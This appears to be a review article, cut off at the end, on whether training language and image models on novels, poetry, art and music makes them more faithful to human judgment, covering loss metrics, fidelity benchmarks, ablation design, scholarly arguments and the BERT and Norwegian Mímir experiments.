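# Does Training on Human Art, Literature and Music Make AI Models Better Reflections of Human Thought?

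## How models learn from human work, and how a reflection of thought can be tested

Generative AI models are programs that learn to produce text, images, music or video by training on very large collections of existing material. Much of that material is human work, including web pages, newspapers, textbooks and computer code as well as novels, poems, songs, paintings and films. Computer scientists, cognitive scientists and literary scholars have begun to ask how the creative works affect a model. They might make it better at its tasks, and they might also make it reflect more closely how people think and what they care about.

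The term creative work covers fiction, poetry, visual art, music and film, and the criticism, history and philosophy that interpret human life. The boundary is blurry (a memoir could fall on either side), and in practice experimenters draw it where library catalogues or dataset labels allow.

The two possible effects are easy to confuse, so they need separate names. Capability is how well a model performs tasks, whether or not it resembles humans. Fidelity is how closely it matches human judgments, concepts, interpretations or concerns. A chess program that beats every grandmaster with moves no grandmaster would consider is highly capable but has little fidelity.

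### From text to a trained model

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses the example "Leiden is beautiful in summer", in which a common splitting method keeps "beautiful" whole and breaks the rarer "Leiden" into "Lei" and "den".

Training then consists of predicting the next token in a stretch of text. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the token that actually comes next would get a slightly higher probability another time. Nobody has to label the data, because the correct answers are already in the text. To predict well across a physics lecture, a recipe and a quarrel between sisters in a novel, a model has to pick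 up grammar, facts and many regularities in how people talk and behave. A novel affects the model at this stage only by changing which words it treats as likely to follow others.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage, in which the model does this on a very large body of data. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) provides unusually full records for six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The largest model went through 15.1 trillion tokens of pretraining on web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual data. The pretraining collection includes about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic data, which is text generated by programs or other models. After pretraining, the largest model went through another 1.9 trillion tokens of "mid-training", the same guessing game on more carefully chosen documents.

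Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as a few thousand sample answers or the collected works of one author. Post-training is the broader term for everything after pretraining that turns a text predictor into an assistant. It usually includes fine-tuning on sample answers, tuning toward answers that human raters (or a model standing in for them) prefer, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a checker scores the attempts. The K2 Team ran reinforcement learning on their largest model in five domains: search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions while declining to answer when the model cannot. The list does not include stories or pictures. Such a model would learn from creative work mostly in pretraining, and the later stages can then strengthen or weaken the effects.

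Most image models learn by removing random noise that the training program has added to pictures, using captions as a guide. After training, they can turn pure noise and a caption into a new picture. Multimodal models, which handle more than one medium, learn from images or sound that an encoder has converted into units they can process alongside text tokens.

### Loss, perplexity and bits

Researchers report how badly a model predicts a text in three interchangeable figures. Loss is the average, over every token in the text, of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and dividing the loss by ln 2 converts it to bits. For a text of N tokens:

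loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(correct token)

perplexity = exp(loss)

bits per token = loss / ln 2

If a model gives the correct word a probability of 0.25, its loss on that word is −ln 0.25 = 1.386 nats, or 2 bits. Its perplexity is 4, meaning it is as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely words. A model that gives one correct word a probability of 0.5 and the next 0.125 has the same average loss. Lower loss and lower perplexity both mean better predictions.

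Lowering a model's loss by one bit per word doubles the probability it gives the correct words, on (geometric) average. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (Roland and So, 2026) reports that including novels in a language model's training text lowered its loss on novels it had never seen by 0.71, or 1.03 bits per word by the paper's conversion. The correct word in a novel therefore became roughly twice as probable, which is a large effect but hardly a surprising one.

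All this assumes that the models split text into tokens in the same way. A model with a smaller vocabulary needs more tokens for the same page, so its loss per token can't be compared directly with that of a model with a larger one. Researchers therefore compare models with different vocabularies using bits per byte, which is the total loss in bits divided by the number of bytes in the text.

### Better at the task, no closer to people

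A model with a lower loss is more capable in one particular way, but not necessarily more faithful to human thought, as research on reading shows. People read words more quickly when the context makes them likely, so a language model's probabilities can predict how long a reader's eyes rest on each word. At first, better models gave better predictions, but later the relationship reversed. In the Pythia models, a research family trained on 300 billion tokens of text, the fit to human reading times improves until about 2 billion tokens of training and then declines.

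Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, propose that the decline comes from the speed of reading. A reader's first look at a word lasts, on average, under a quarter of a second. That is too short to work out the full meaning of everything before it, so reading time seems to depend on simple statistics about single words and short runs of neighbouring words. Models learn these statistics early in training and later come to use richer context. In eye-tracking data, the models whose probabilities most resembled these simple statistics predicted reading times best. Heavily trained models therefore predict text better but reading times worse. Reading speed reflects only a small part of human thought, and a model that predicts it poorly could still match people's opinions of a book.

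The values that models express show a similar gap. *Evaluating AI Alignment in LLMs* (2025) compared 75 models and found that larger, newer and more capable ones did not reliably match human value priorities more closely. Several smaller variants matched them better than the flagship models did.

In other research, fidelity does rise with general ability. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) found that models' skill at forecasting people's answers correlates very strongly (r = 0.94) with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) of difficult knowledge questions. So if a model becomes more humanlike after training on novels, the cause may be something specific to novels or a general improvement in ability that also raised its fidelity score. An experiment that measures only fidelity cannot distinguish these explanations.

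### Three tests of fidelity

The most direct test is whether a model predicts what people say or choose. In *CogGym*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 50 language models the materials from 258 experiments that cognitive scientists had run on people. The experiments covered judgments such as who deserves blame for a bad outcome or what somebody else believes. They scored agreement by R², the squared correlation between average human answers and average model answers. The best models reached 0.59 on experiments in text, 0.58 on images and 0.43 on video. To see how well people predict people, the researchers split the human participants into random halves and got values between 0.92 and 0.95.

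The models in that comparison date from April 2024 to April 2026, and over those two years their fit to human answers rose far more slowly than their scores in science, mathematics and coding. Wu and colleagues suspect the cause is the training pipeline, which has many problems with checkable answers and relatively few graded human judgments. The slower rise doesn't seem to be because the models have surpassed people. On the 11 experiments that came with accuracy figures, people averaged 79% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 73%, a difference within chance, and the model tended to resemble people more where its accuracy was higher relative to theirs. Eleven experiments is a small sample, but many of the others ask for opinions about blame or permissibility, where there is no right answer and so no way for a model to be more accurate than people.

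The SimBench benchmark scores how well a model predicts the full spread of people's answers, since an average can hide disagreement. One question asks whether to divert a train that will kill five people onto a track where it will kill two. If 70% of people would divert it and a model predicts 80%, the model is off by 10 percentage points. Predicting an even split would be off by 20, so the model scores 100 × (1 − 10/20) = 50. A perfect forecast scores 100, and one no better than an even split scores 0. (The benchmark itself divides by an average over each dataset to keep scores stable.) The best of the 45 models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced, scored 40.8. Hu and colleagues also found that instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests, improved forecasts on questions where most people agree but worsened them where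 people are divided. Instruction tuning could therefore weaken any sense of human variety that a model gets from literature in pretraining.

A model can also give humanlike answers for unhuman reasons, so some researchers test whether it represents things as similar when people judge them to be similar. If people find a violin more like a cello than like a spade, the model's internal representation of a violin should also be closer to its representation of a cello than to that of a spade. Researchers can also use brain recordings instead of spoken judgments. Results so far are mixed. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) reports that larger multimodal models start out closer to human similarity judgments, and *Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025) reports that better-performing models generally align more closely with brain activity. But *Surprisal from Larger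 Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) reports that word probabilities from larger models fit brain scans worse.

Neither approach suits a question such as why a passage is ironic, where informed people disagree and majority opinion settles little. The test there has to be whether informed people find a model's readings and responses defensible. *From annotation to reasoning* (Hershcovich, Conroy and Bjerring-Hansen, 2026) takes an example from Karen Blixen's story "The Supper at Elsinore". The narrator likens an old woman's arrival in Copenhagen, after a hard winter journey, to entering the "new Jerusalem" of the Book of Revelation. One reader may connect the image with her approaching death. Another may see gentle comedy, with the old woman inspecting heaven as practically as she inspects the city. A scholar who prefers the comic reading can still recognise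 a well-supported case for the other.

Hershcovich and colleagues propose that experts separately judge whether a model's reading contains plain errors such as invented evidence, how well the evidence supports it, and how plausible they personally find it. This test comes closest to what most people would mean by a model that understands literature, but it is also the least developed of the three. Nobody has yet shown that experts can apply it consistently, and the results will depend partly on who the experts are.

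### What an ablation must hold fixed

If a model with novels in its training data does better on one of these tests, researchers need an ablation to show that the novels caused the improvement. An ablation is an experiment that trains matched models with and without one ingredient. Roland and So trained two copies of BERT, an early language model that learns by filling in hidden words, with the same architecture and settings. One copy received 2 billion words of Wikipedia, and the other received 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia and 500 million words of novels. They kept the total fixed so that any gain could not be due to the second copy having more text. But this meant the second copy also had less Wikipedia. Any ablation that keeps the total fixed compares novels with the text they replace, so it can't isolate the effect of adding novels.

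The number of training steps (rounds of adjustment to the parameters) also has to match. In *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*, a Norwegian study of books and newspapers, de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024) gave each core model 64,000 steps of 4 million tokens. Even a careful design leaves something unequal, and here the same number of steps meant about three passes through the smaller collection and two through the larger one.

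A model trained on the test passages may also score well from memory, so Roland and So set aside a tenth of their novels before training and tested on passages from those. Famous books are harder to control for, because even if the book itself is left out of training, much of its content is on the web in quotations, summaries and study guides. Hershcovich and colleagues therefore recommend testing on less familiar works, where a model cannot recite existing commentary.

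Even with these precautions, the results of small ablations are fragile. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a model of 125 million parameters on two versions of the same web collection, one with stricter removal of duplicates. The original version looked better at one common learning rate (the size of each adjustment), but the stricter version looked better at a slightly higher one. Across 23 candidate datasets, the rankings from small models at a standard learning rate differed greatly from those of a tuned model of a billion parameters. When the small models used a very low learning rate, the rankings agreed closely, with a rank correlation above 0.95. Results also vary by chance between runs. A narrow win for one dataset in one small run at one setting is therefore weak evidence about large models.

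Testing which of two finished models understands people better would be much cheaper, but it cannot isolate the effect of data. For example, the largest K2-Horizon model and Beam, an open model from the company Reflection, both appeared in November 2026 and use about 23 billion parameters for each token, but they differ in many other ways. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection pretrained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens, against 15.1 trillion for K2-Horizon. Beam's vocabulary has about 152,000 entries and K2-Horizon's about 250,000. Reflection ran reinforcement learning for four weeks, while the K2 Team ran it for about five days. If Beam then wrote the more convincing short story, a difference in the novels used for training would be only one of dozens of possible explanations. These two developers publish a good deal, but most commercial laboratories leave the data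 recipe out of their technical reports, so an outsider usually cannot find out how many novels went into their models.

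## The arguments that creative work carries what other data lacks, and the arguments against

Web pages, newspapers and forum posts already describe human life at length, so anyone who expects novels, paintings or songs to do something special for a model has to explain what other data lacks. There are four arguments: fiction records things factual writing can't, artists put more thought into each line, pictures and sound carry what words leave out, and people who read fiction understand other minds better. Some of these could be right and others wrong, since a model might learn a great deal from the dialogue in novels and nothing useful from paintings.

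### Inner states and invented cases

People who write factually about others mostly can't see what those others are thinking. A reporter can record that a minister smiled and thanked a rival, but can only guess that the minister was frightened. A novelist can state it. In the sentence "'How good of you to come,' said Anna, who had hoped the snow would stop him," the reader learns both what Anna said and that she had wanted the opposite. A transcript of the same conversation would include her remark but not her thought. To predict sentences like this one, a model has to learn something about how thoughts and speech go together.

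The literary historian Catherine Gallagher explains in "The Rise of Fictionality" (2006) how novelists gained this freedom. Gallagher writes that before the middle of the eighteenth century, readers mostly met either fantastic tales that nobody could take for fact or plausible stories that claimed to be true, such as *Robinson Crusoe*, which Daniel Defoe presented as the memoir of a real man. English novelists then began to write plausible stories about openly invented characters. Since these characters were not real people, nobody could contradict the narrator, who could therefore know everything they felt. Readers learned to entertain a story without believing it, a habit that Gallagher connects with modern commerce, where merchants also have to think through things that may never happen.

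In "Ten Theses about Fictionality" (2015), the narrative theorists Henrik Skov Nielsen, James Phelan and Richard Walsh define fictionality broadly, as openly signalled invention, which people use in jokes, thought experiments and political speeches as well as in novels. An engineer who says "suppose the bridge collapses tomorrow" is inventing an event to make a point about a real bridge. Such everyday use supports the idea that invention is a basic part of human thinking, and that a model without it would miss something. But it also weakens the case for novels in particular, because ordinary web text is full of similar hypotheticals.

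The psychologists Raymond Mar and Keith Oatley make a version of this argument, proposing that fictional stories simulate the social world in a simplified form that makes its rules easier to see. *Cognitive Effects and Correlates of Reading Fiction* (Wimmer, Currie and colleagues, 2024) describes this model along with several experiments that complicate it, in which readers picked up false information from stories even though they knew that authors make things up. A language model could do the same, although the surrounding story usually contains plenty of clues that the text is fiction.

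The argument also depends on invented thoughts resembling real ones, and they may not. Novelists choose thoughts that advance a plot or reveal a character, and their characters rarely dwell on trivial worries. Diaries, letters and forum posts about failing marriages report real feelings at first hand, and web collections contain a lot of them. Novels probably add a view of several minds in one scene, including minds that misread each other, which no diarist can give with authority.

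Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology, makes a more general objection in *The AI Mirror* (2024). Vallor argues that an AI system returns patterns of human thought without thinking, much as a mirror shows a face without having one. The reflection is also distorted, because it shows only what people recorded and enlarges whatever dominates the record. It reflects the past, while people in new circumstances have to decide what to value next. A Victorian novel that gives a housemaid two lines preserves almost nothing of what she thought, and adding thousands of similar novels would not supply what is missing.

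Vallor is right that no amount of past expression adds up to human thought. But web text is also partial and about the past. This objection is a reason to doubt that a model can reflect human thought completely, but it doesn't settle whether a model trained on novels reflects people better than one trained without them.

### How much thought goes into a line

A forum post can take a minute to write, but Keith Holyoak, a cognitive psychologist who also writes poetry, worked on and off for three and a half months on a poem of 18 lines and about 120 words. If a writer keeps removing whatever doesn't matter, a model should learn more about what people care about from the remaining words than from the same number of words on a product page.

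*Meaning Is Not A Metric* (Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues, 2025) gives some support to this by distinguishing thin from thick description. Thin description is numerical, like the attendance figure for a funeral. It forces different cases into a standard form, which strips out the context that gave an activity its meaning. Thick description uses words and keeps that context, as in an account of who refused to sit beside whom at the funeral. But the distinction favours any detailed account in words, so an anthropologist's field notes would serve as well as a short story.

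The training loss counts every token equally, so 120 words of a poem affect the parameters about as much as 120 words about a vacuum cleaner, and nothing in the training signal indicates that the poem took months to write. Revision therefore helps a model only if it leaves richer patterns in the text, or if the developer trains the model on that text more often. Revision also removes evidence of how the poet thought. In *Human versus artificial creativity* (2025), Holyoak recalls rejecting "drifter" as a rhyme for "sifter" because it was forced and obvious, and adding a "you" to a poem that had begun with only an "I", to create emotional distance. Those decisions show the poet's thinking more plainly than the finished lines, which contain only the results.

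Models may also lose what is rare in creative work. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, argue that models are best understood as a new way for people to use information that other people have gathered, in the same family as print, markets and bureaucracies. A price reduces a great deal of knowledge about supply and demand to one number and loses most of the detail, and a model does something similar with text and images. Because a model reproduces probabilities on average, it tends to be most accurate about common situations in its data and least accurate about rare ones. An original poem is rare more or less by definition, so the compression may discard what makes it original.

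Farrell and colleagues also write that models have "no conception of truth and falsity" and simply sample from what they have absorbed. Cosma Shalizi, one of the four, was blunter in a note on the article (2025), calling models "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval". Farrell and Shalizi take the same position in *AI as Social Technology* (2026), which calls it a category error to treat large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

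The remark about truth fits pretraining much better than it fits current training as a whole, because reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers rewards a model for being right. A story has no such answer to check, so the objection has more force for creative work than for science. It is still an odd objection to creative training data. If a model is a compressed library, its contents matter a great deal, and someone could accept everything in Farrell and colleagues' account and still want more novels in the training data.

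Holyoak objects that the important material never reaches the page. Holyoak's own poem began with a line from a television version of *The Leopard*, in which a dying prince says that he must search the ashes of his mistakes for a little happiness. Two months earlier Holyoak's house had burned down, and Holyoak had watched workers in protective suits sift through the ruins of the neighbourhood. Other parts of the poem came from a patch of sea grass off a Swedish island and from the stare of a newborn son fifteen years before. Holyoak then gave the prince's line to GPT-5, which produced 18 lines of rhymed couplets in well under a minute. Two poets read both poems without knowing which was which, and both picked out the machine's. One of them called it "a closed system of platitudes".

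The evidence is limited to one poem by Holyoak, who also ran the study, and one unrevised attempt by a model that newer ones have since replaced. Some of the details Holyoak gives about the poem also weaken the argument. The idea came from a drama based on a novel. The image of last year's first snowflake came from looking up rhymes in a dictionary, and it never snows where Holyoak lives. Holyoak concedes that a model might have written the poem after training on many similar ones.

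Holyoak also asked GPT-5 to interpret the poem, which had never been online, and found nothing to dispute in its interpretation. This result matters more for fidelity, because the model could apparently read the poem well without whatever experience went into writing it.

Holyoak also argues that art is partly defined by where it came from, a claim that such results can't refute. A footprint is a mark made by a foot, and a perfect copy made some other way is a fake. On this view, a model's poem is also a fake, however good it gets. But the argument doesn't bear on whether training on poems makes the model's judgments more like ours.

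### What words leave out

A model trained only on text seems bound to miss part of what people respond to, and pictures and recordings could supply it. The caption "a woman reading a letter by a window" fits many paintings, but it leaves out the light, how close the painter stood, and whether the news is bad. A written score likewise gives the pitches and lengths of the notes but very little about how a singer delays a note.

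The obvious reply is that text may already contain much of what a model would otherwise learn from pictures and songs. Critics, diarists and listeners have described both in great detail, and they tend to describe the parts that mattered to them. How much of this information text contains has to be tested, and the answer could easily differ between colour, facial expression and rhythm.

Klein, Martin and colleagues (2025) give a more radical reply in *Provocations from the Humanities for Generative AI Research*. Their first claim is that "models make words, but people make meaning". They draw on the critic Roland Barthes, who held that a text's meaning depends on the reader's interpretation and not on what the author intended. On this view, a poem or painting doesn't contain its meaning in a form that a training program could extract. Their example is *Constab Ballads*, a 1912 book by the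 Jamaican-American poet Claude McKay. To interpret it, a scholar has to read McKay's version of Jamaican dialect, know Caribbean history and American literature, and understand how the book first appeared in print and how editors later put it online.

*Calibrated Ambiguity in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) reports that humans respond to pictures with cultural references, while models describe what the pictures show. A model can evidently process an image without making the cultural associations that people do.

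But people have written down a lot of what they bring to a text. The history and literary criticism that a reader of McKay needs are mostly in books, and developers can train a model on those too. So the objection is strong against training on the works alone, but much weaker if the training data also includes the reviews, letters, histories and arguments around them. Klein and colleagues would probably still deny that such a model understands McKay, since they think readers supply the intention and care that make a model seem to know something. They are closer to the advocates on the data itself, because they criticise developers for treating training text as interchangeable, like oil, and ask them to consider its cultural characteristics as well as its effect on performance.

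### What reading fiction does to people

In 2013 the psychologists David Kidd and Emanuele Castano reported in *Science* that reading short passages of literary fiction immediately improved people's scores on the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, which shows photographs of people's eyes and asks which word describes each person's mental state. Popular fiction and nonfiction did not have the same effect. By analogy, if novels teach people about other minds, they might teach models too.

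Attempts to repeat the result have mostly failed. *Does reading a single passage of literary fiction really improve theory of mind?* (Panero et al., 2016) combined the work of three research groups, with 792 participants in total, and found no support for the result. Kidd and Castano replied that the groups had kept data from people who didn't read the passages or skipped another test, and that random assignment had failed. Panero and colleagues then pointed out that Kidd and Castano's own reanalysis still did not reproduce the original pattern.

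FORRT's *Reading Literary Fiction Improves Theory of Mind*, an entry in an online register of replications, lists six papers. Four failed to replicate the effect, one succeeded and one had mixed results. The mixed results came from Kidd and Castano, who wrote the original 2013 paper. The successful replication was *The Effect of Reading a Short Passage of Literary Fiction*, by van Kuijk, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2018). Before running it, they had examined the distribution of p-values in the 2013 paper and judged its evidence weak.

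The results are less discouraging when many studies are pooled. Meta-analysts use Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' average scores measured in standard deviations. In *Fiction reading has a small positive impact on social cognition*, Dodell-Feder and Tamir (2017) pooled 14 experiments and found a g of about 0.15. Wimmer and colleagues later analyzed 70 experiments with about 11,000 participants and found an overall benefit of 0.14. If scores are normally distributed, a g of 0.14 means that a randomly chosen fiction reader would outscore a randomly chosen control participant about 54% of the time.

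Fiction had an advantage of 0.23 over reading nothing, but only 0.10 over reading nonfiction. Wimmer and colleagues found reliable benefits only for empathy (0.16) and for mentalizing, or working out what others think (0.15), and not for knowledge, moral thinking or attitudes to other social groups. So fiction probably does help people understand others, but the effect is small, and part of it comes from reading anything at all.

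These experiments are a poor match for pretraining. Most participants read a few thousand words at one sitting, which is too little to build a skill. Wimmer and colleagues think priming is a more likely explanation, meaning that a story puts readers in a frame of mind to think about people. The nearest equivalent for a model is a story in the prompt, which changes none of its parameters. Pretraining is more like a lifetime of reading, and the evidence for the effects of that is correlational. Across 114 studies and about 30,500 people, lifetime exposure to fiction correlated with cognitive skills at r = 0.16, which accounts for under 3% of the variation. The correlation was strongest for verbal ability, and people with better verbal skills may simply read more novels.

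Only a few experiments have asked people to read for longer. Wimmer, Currie and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 104 people to read a whole book over seven days and found no difference between the groups immediately afterwards or a week later.

Even a solid result from human readers would transfer poorly to language models. An adult reader has already spent decades among other people, so a novel can add only a little to what they know. A language model starts with no knowledge of people and learns about them only from its training data. Fiction might therefore do far more for a model than for a person, or it might do less, because the model lacks the experience that lets a person recognise what the novelist is describing. Of the four arguments, this one gives the weakest reason to expect a benefit from training on creative work.

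### Interpretive AI

Some humanities scholars want to change AI in a different way. In *Doing AI Differently*, a white paper from the Alan Turing Institute, Hemment, Kommers and colleagues (2025) call for "interpretive AI", which they define as "systems designed to handle plurality, ambiguity, and contextual meaning as core capabilities". They complain that current assistants combine everything the model was trained on into one authoritative view that seems to come from no particular perspective. They want systems that can handle several valid interpretations of the same thing, alternatives to the few designs that dominate the field, and ways for people and models to interpret things together.

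*Computational Hermeneutics* (Kommers, Ahnert and colleagues, 2026) derives three requirements for AI systems from hermeneutics, the study of interpretation. Situatedness means treating meaning as dependent on context. *Huckleberry Finn*, for example, reads differently today than it did to Americans when it first appeared. Plurality means accepting that several readings can be valid at once, because what looks like bias to one community may be a cherished value in another. Ambiguity means leaving conflicts between readings open where they are part of the point. A poem may need "light" to refer to both weight and illumination, although a program that has to decide between them should pick one.

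Kommers and colleagues derive three rules for benchmarks from these demands. A test should run over several exchanges instead of scoring a single answer, include the people who use the system, and measure the cultural setting along with the output. These rules would exclude most tests in common use. For instance, a benchmark that scores models against the majority answer penalizes well-supported minority readings. The expert judgment that Hershcovich and colleagues propose comes closer to meeting the demands.

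Kommers and colleagues also resist comparing models to a static mirror, because they hold that models already interpret, though not as people do. Readers understand a line of a poem in light of the whole poem, then revise their sense of the whole in light of the line. A transformer, the usual design for a language model, does something similar when it updates its representation of each token in light of the others. The resemblance is real, but it holds equally when the model processes a tax form, and it doesn't show whether the resulting interpretation is good.

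This is different from claiming that models need more art in their training data. A company could hire literary scholars to design its tests without adding any novels to its training data, or add novels and keep testing its models with multiple-choice questions. The two claims overlap somewhat, since Hemment and colleagues ask for specially made data sets and for training methods that expose models to diverse interpretations. But they say explicitly that adding humanities perspectives to the existing process won't be enough, and that those perspectives have to shape the design itself.

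Their evidence that this would improve models is thin. They cite DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, which they say achieved competitive performance by bringing humanities scholars into its technical teams. Nobody has compared DeepSeek's models with versions built without those scholars, so the example shows only that a successful company hired some. Later gains in science, mathematics and coding also count against the white paper's claim that similar models trained on similar data were stagnating. A narrower complaint has held up better, because the CogGym comparison found that models' fit to human judgments has risen much more slowly than their scores in those subjects. *Reciprocal Collaboration* (Cushing, Little and Osti, 2026) notes that scholars who make such proposals acknowledge how little AI researchers have taken them up.

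### Predictions that could fail

If the argument from inner states is right, a model with novels in its pretraining data will answer questions about what people believe, want or hide better than a matched model with the same amount of diaries, interviews and forum posts instead. The choice of comparison text matters because Wikipedia, which Roland and So used, contains little dialogue and few private thoughts, so almost any writing about people talking might do better. If the diaries, interviews and forum posts worked as well as novels, the argument would support only a claim about personal writing in general.

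The cleanest test of the density argument would be to train one model on early drafts and another on finished versions of the same works, with equal numbers of tokens. Large collections of drafts are hard to find, so researchers might have to use edited and unedited stories of the same genre instead. The finished work should teach more per token about human concerns, but it might not, because drafts contain hesitations and wrong turns that editing removes.

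Researchers could test whether pictures and sound add anything by training one model on the works and another on long written descriptions of them. They would then ask both models, in words, questions that depend on looking or listening, such as which of two colours seems colder or which of two melodies sounds more hesitant. If the model trained on descriptions answered as well as the other, then at least for those judgments, people had already put what the model needed into words.

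If stories affect models as they affect human readers, training on them should help a model with empathy and with working out what others think, but do little for its factual knowledge. If the model improved just as much at chemistry, it would have become more capable in general, and the studies of human readers would not explain why.

The objections can also be tested. If readers make the meaning, a model trained on novels together with reviews, letters and criticism should give more defensible readings than one trained on extra novels instead. If models lose whatever is rare, as Farrell and colleagues expect, they should match human responses less closely for situations and verse forms that are less common in the training data.

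To test Vallor's claim that models face backward, researchers need a model whose training data stops at a known date. Klein and colleagues mention one that the literary scholar Ted Underwood and collaborators were training only on nineteenth-century English writing. If Vallor is right, such a model should miss later changes in what people value, even if more novels from before the cut-off are added to its training data. If the added novels did help, that would mean novelists had recorded the beginnings of those changes before most other writers.

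Holyoak's argument about experience implies that expert readers who don't know the source will prefer the human poem, even when the model has trained on a lot of similar poetry and had time to revise. Repeated ties or wins for the model would count against this argument. The argument about authenticity implies nothing about the poems themselves, so no comparison of poems could refute it.

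## What novels and other books change in a language model

In 2018 OpenAI trained its first GPT model on BookCorpus, a collection of about seven thousand novels, many of them romance and fantasy. Google soon trained BERT on the same novels plus English Wikipedia. According to Roland and So, BookCorpus appealed to computational linguists partly because it contained whole texts with the sentences in order. Literary quality had little to do with the choice. Many engineers also believed that the language of fiction was rich enough to cover every kind of social situation, but hardly anyone had tested the idea.

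### BERT with and without novels

In 2021, Roland and So collected a new set of novels from Smashwords, a website for self-published e-books. These novels made up a quarter of the second BERT model's training text, and Wikipedia made up the rest. To test the two models, they hid one word at a time in 100-word passages that weren't in either model's training text, and counted how often each model's top prediction was right.

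| Test | Wikipedia only | Wikipedia and novels |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles: correct guesses | 65% | 63% |
| Wikipedia articles: loss | 1.72 | 1.88 |
| Novels: correct guesses | 54% | 66% |
| Novels: loss | 2.38 | 1.66 |

Loss on novels fell by about one bit per word, as mentioned earlier. In terms of perplexity, the model went from choosing among about eleven equally likely words to about five. On Wikipedia, loss rose by 0.16 nats, or 0.23 bits, which made the correct word about 15% less probable.

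A model nearly always predicts best the kind of text it trained on, so the gain doesn't show that novels are especially instructive. The Wikipedia model correctly predicted 54% of the hidden words in novels without having trained on any, so much of what it takes to predict popular fiction is evidently ordinary English. The mixed model also predicted novels better than Wikipedia, even though it had trained on three times as much Wikipedia. This might suggest that a line of fiction doesn't hold more thought than a line of an encyclopedia, but these were mostly genre novels, and Wikipedia is full of names and dates that nobody could guess from context.

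### The words and scenes that improved

The mixed model did worse overall on Wikipedia articles but reliably better on about thirty words. Eight of them are pronouns, such as "you", "she" and "them". Others include "know", "want", "eyes", "could", "would", "something", "nothing", "say" and "asks". The mixed model did worse on names, and "michelle" and "ronnie" were among the five words with the largest declines.

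Roland and So think the pattern shows what fiction teaches. A name in an encyclopedia refers to a real person outside the text, while a pronoun refers to someone the text has already introduced. To predict "she" correctly, a model has to keep track of who is in the scene, sometimes over several sentences. The verbs and the words for possibility would come from characters who want things and wonder what they could do.

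A simpler explanation is that the mixed model saw far more examples of the words "you" and "want", which are common in novels and rare in Wikipedia. In the Wikipedia test articles, "wouldn't" occurred only inside quotation marks, which suggests that part of the improvement was in predicting quoted speech. The list also includes "scorer" and the signs for the euro and the pound, which are hard to connect with fictional minds.

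The improvement on "know" and "want" is what we would expect if the argument from inner states is right. But a model can also get better at "want" by learning that it often follows "do you", and this experiment had no questions about what a character wants or believes.

The researchers also had the models write sentences by hiding a random word and predicting it, hundreds of times over. The Wikipedia model produced sentences about elections in British India and positions on the Billboard chart. In the sample from the mixed model, about half the sentences contained dialogue, and another quarter described a character's thoughts or actions. One sentence read "wait. our man died?" Novels had supplied only a quarter of the training words, yet about three quarters of the output sounded like a novel. The method favours words that are common in the training data, and the sample had only fifty sentences,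 so the exact proportion means little. Still, the result suggests that text making up a minority of the training data can have a large effect on how a model writes.

Finally, Roland and So ranked passages from unseen novels by how much training on fiction had helped BERT, and kept the top passage from each of fifty authors. Every passage had several characters talking, thinking or touching. Most came from a turning point in the story, and nearly all included at least one man and one woman. In the top example, from Christina Tetreault's romance *The Courage to Love*, a man at a hospital bedside clenches his jaw, and the woman in the bed can tell he wants to argue. Roland and So conclude that BERT learned from fiction how people read one another's intentions from outward signs.

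The ranking can't really support that. It picks out wording that a model trained on novels predicts easily and a model without that training doesn't, and stock phrases fit that description very well. A model can learn that "jaw" tends to follow "clenched his" without learning why anyone clenches a jaw. The ranking would probably also miss the lines a novelist worked hardest on, since an original line stays hard to predict however many novels a model has been trained on.

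This version of BERT has about 110 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and it fills in missing words, whereas a modern assistant continues a text. A model trained on trillions of words from the web already gets a huge number of examples of "you" and "want" from forums, so the same novels might add much less. The Smashwords novels are also weak evidence of what Chekhov or Toni Morrison would add.

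### Fiction, nonfiction and newspapers in Norwegian

The Mímir project in Norway tested much larger models, with 7 billion parameters. Organisations representing Norwegian rights-holders wanted compensation for the use of their work in training, so the Ministry of Culture and Equality instructed the National Library to find out what that work contributes. The library has digitised almost every book in Norwegian, which let de la Rosa and colleagues train the models on text that few other researchers can use. They tested the models on 28 tasks, grouped the tasks into nine skills, and added up the scores.

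The base dataset had 40 billion words of web pages, code, government reports, Wikipedia, and books and newspapers that were out of copyright or openly licensed. The extended dataset had 82 billion, including about 18 billion from protected books and 9 billion from protected newspapers. The model trained on the extended dataset scored 6.73% higher. That figure slightly overstates the effect of the protected books and newspapers, because the team also added more code and more text in Swedish, English and other languages to keep the proportions of the languages the same. About a third of the additional words came from neither protected books nor protected newspapers.

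To compare the effects of different kinds of text, the team trained the finished base model for another 10,000 steps on each of nine sub-corpora separately. Newspapers raised the total score by 6.37%, nonfiction books by about 3.2%, and the two together by 6.52%. Fiction lowered it by 1.40%. Translated books also lowered it, by about 1.1% according to the paper's detailed scores, although the paper's text names fiction as the only sub-corpus that did harm. Many of the translated books may well be novels.

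| Skill | Base | With fiction | With nonfiction books | With newspapers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | 69.5 | 74.2 | 76.3 | 76.6 |
| Fairness and truthfulness | 53.5 | 48.0 | 56.5 | 48.0 |
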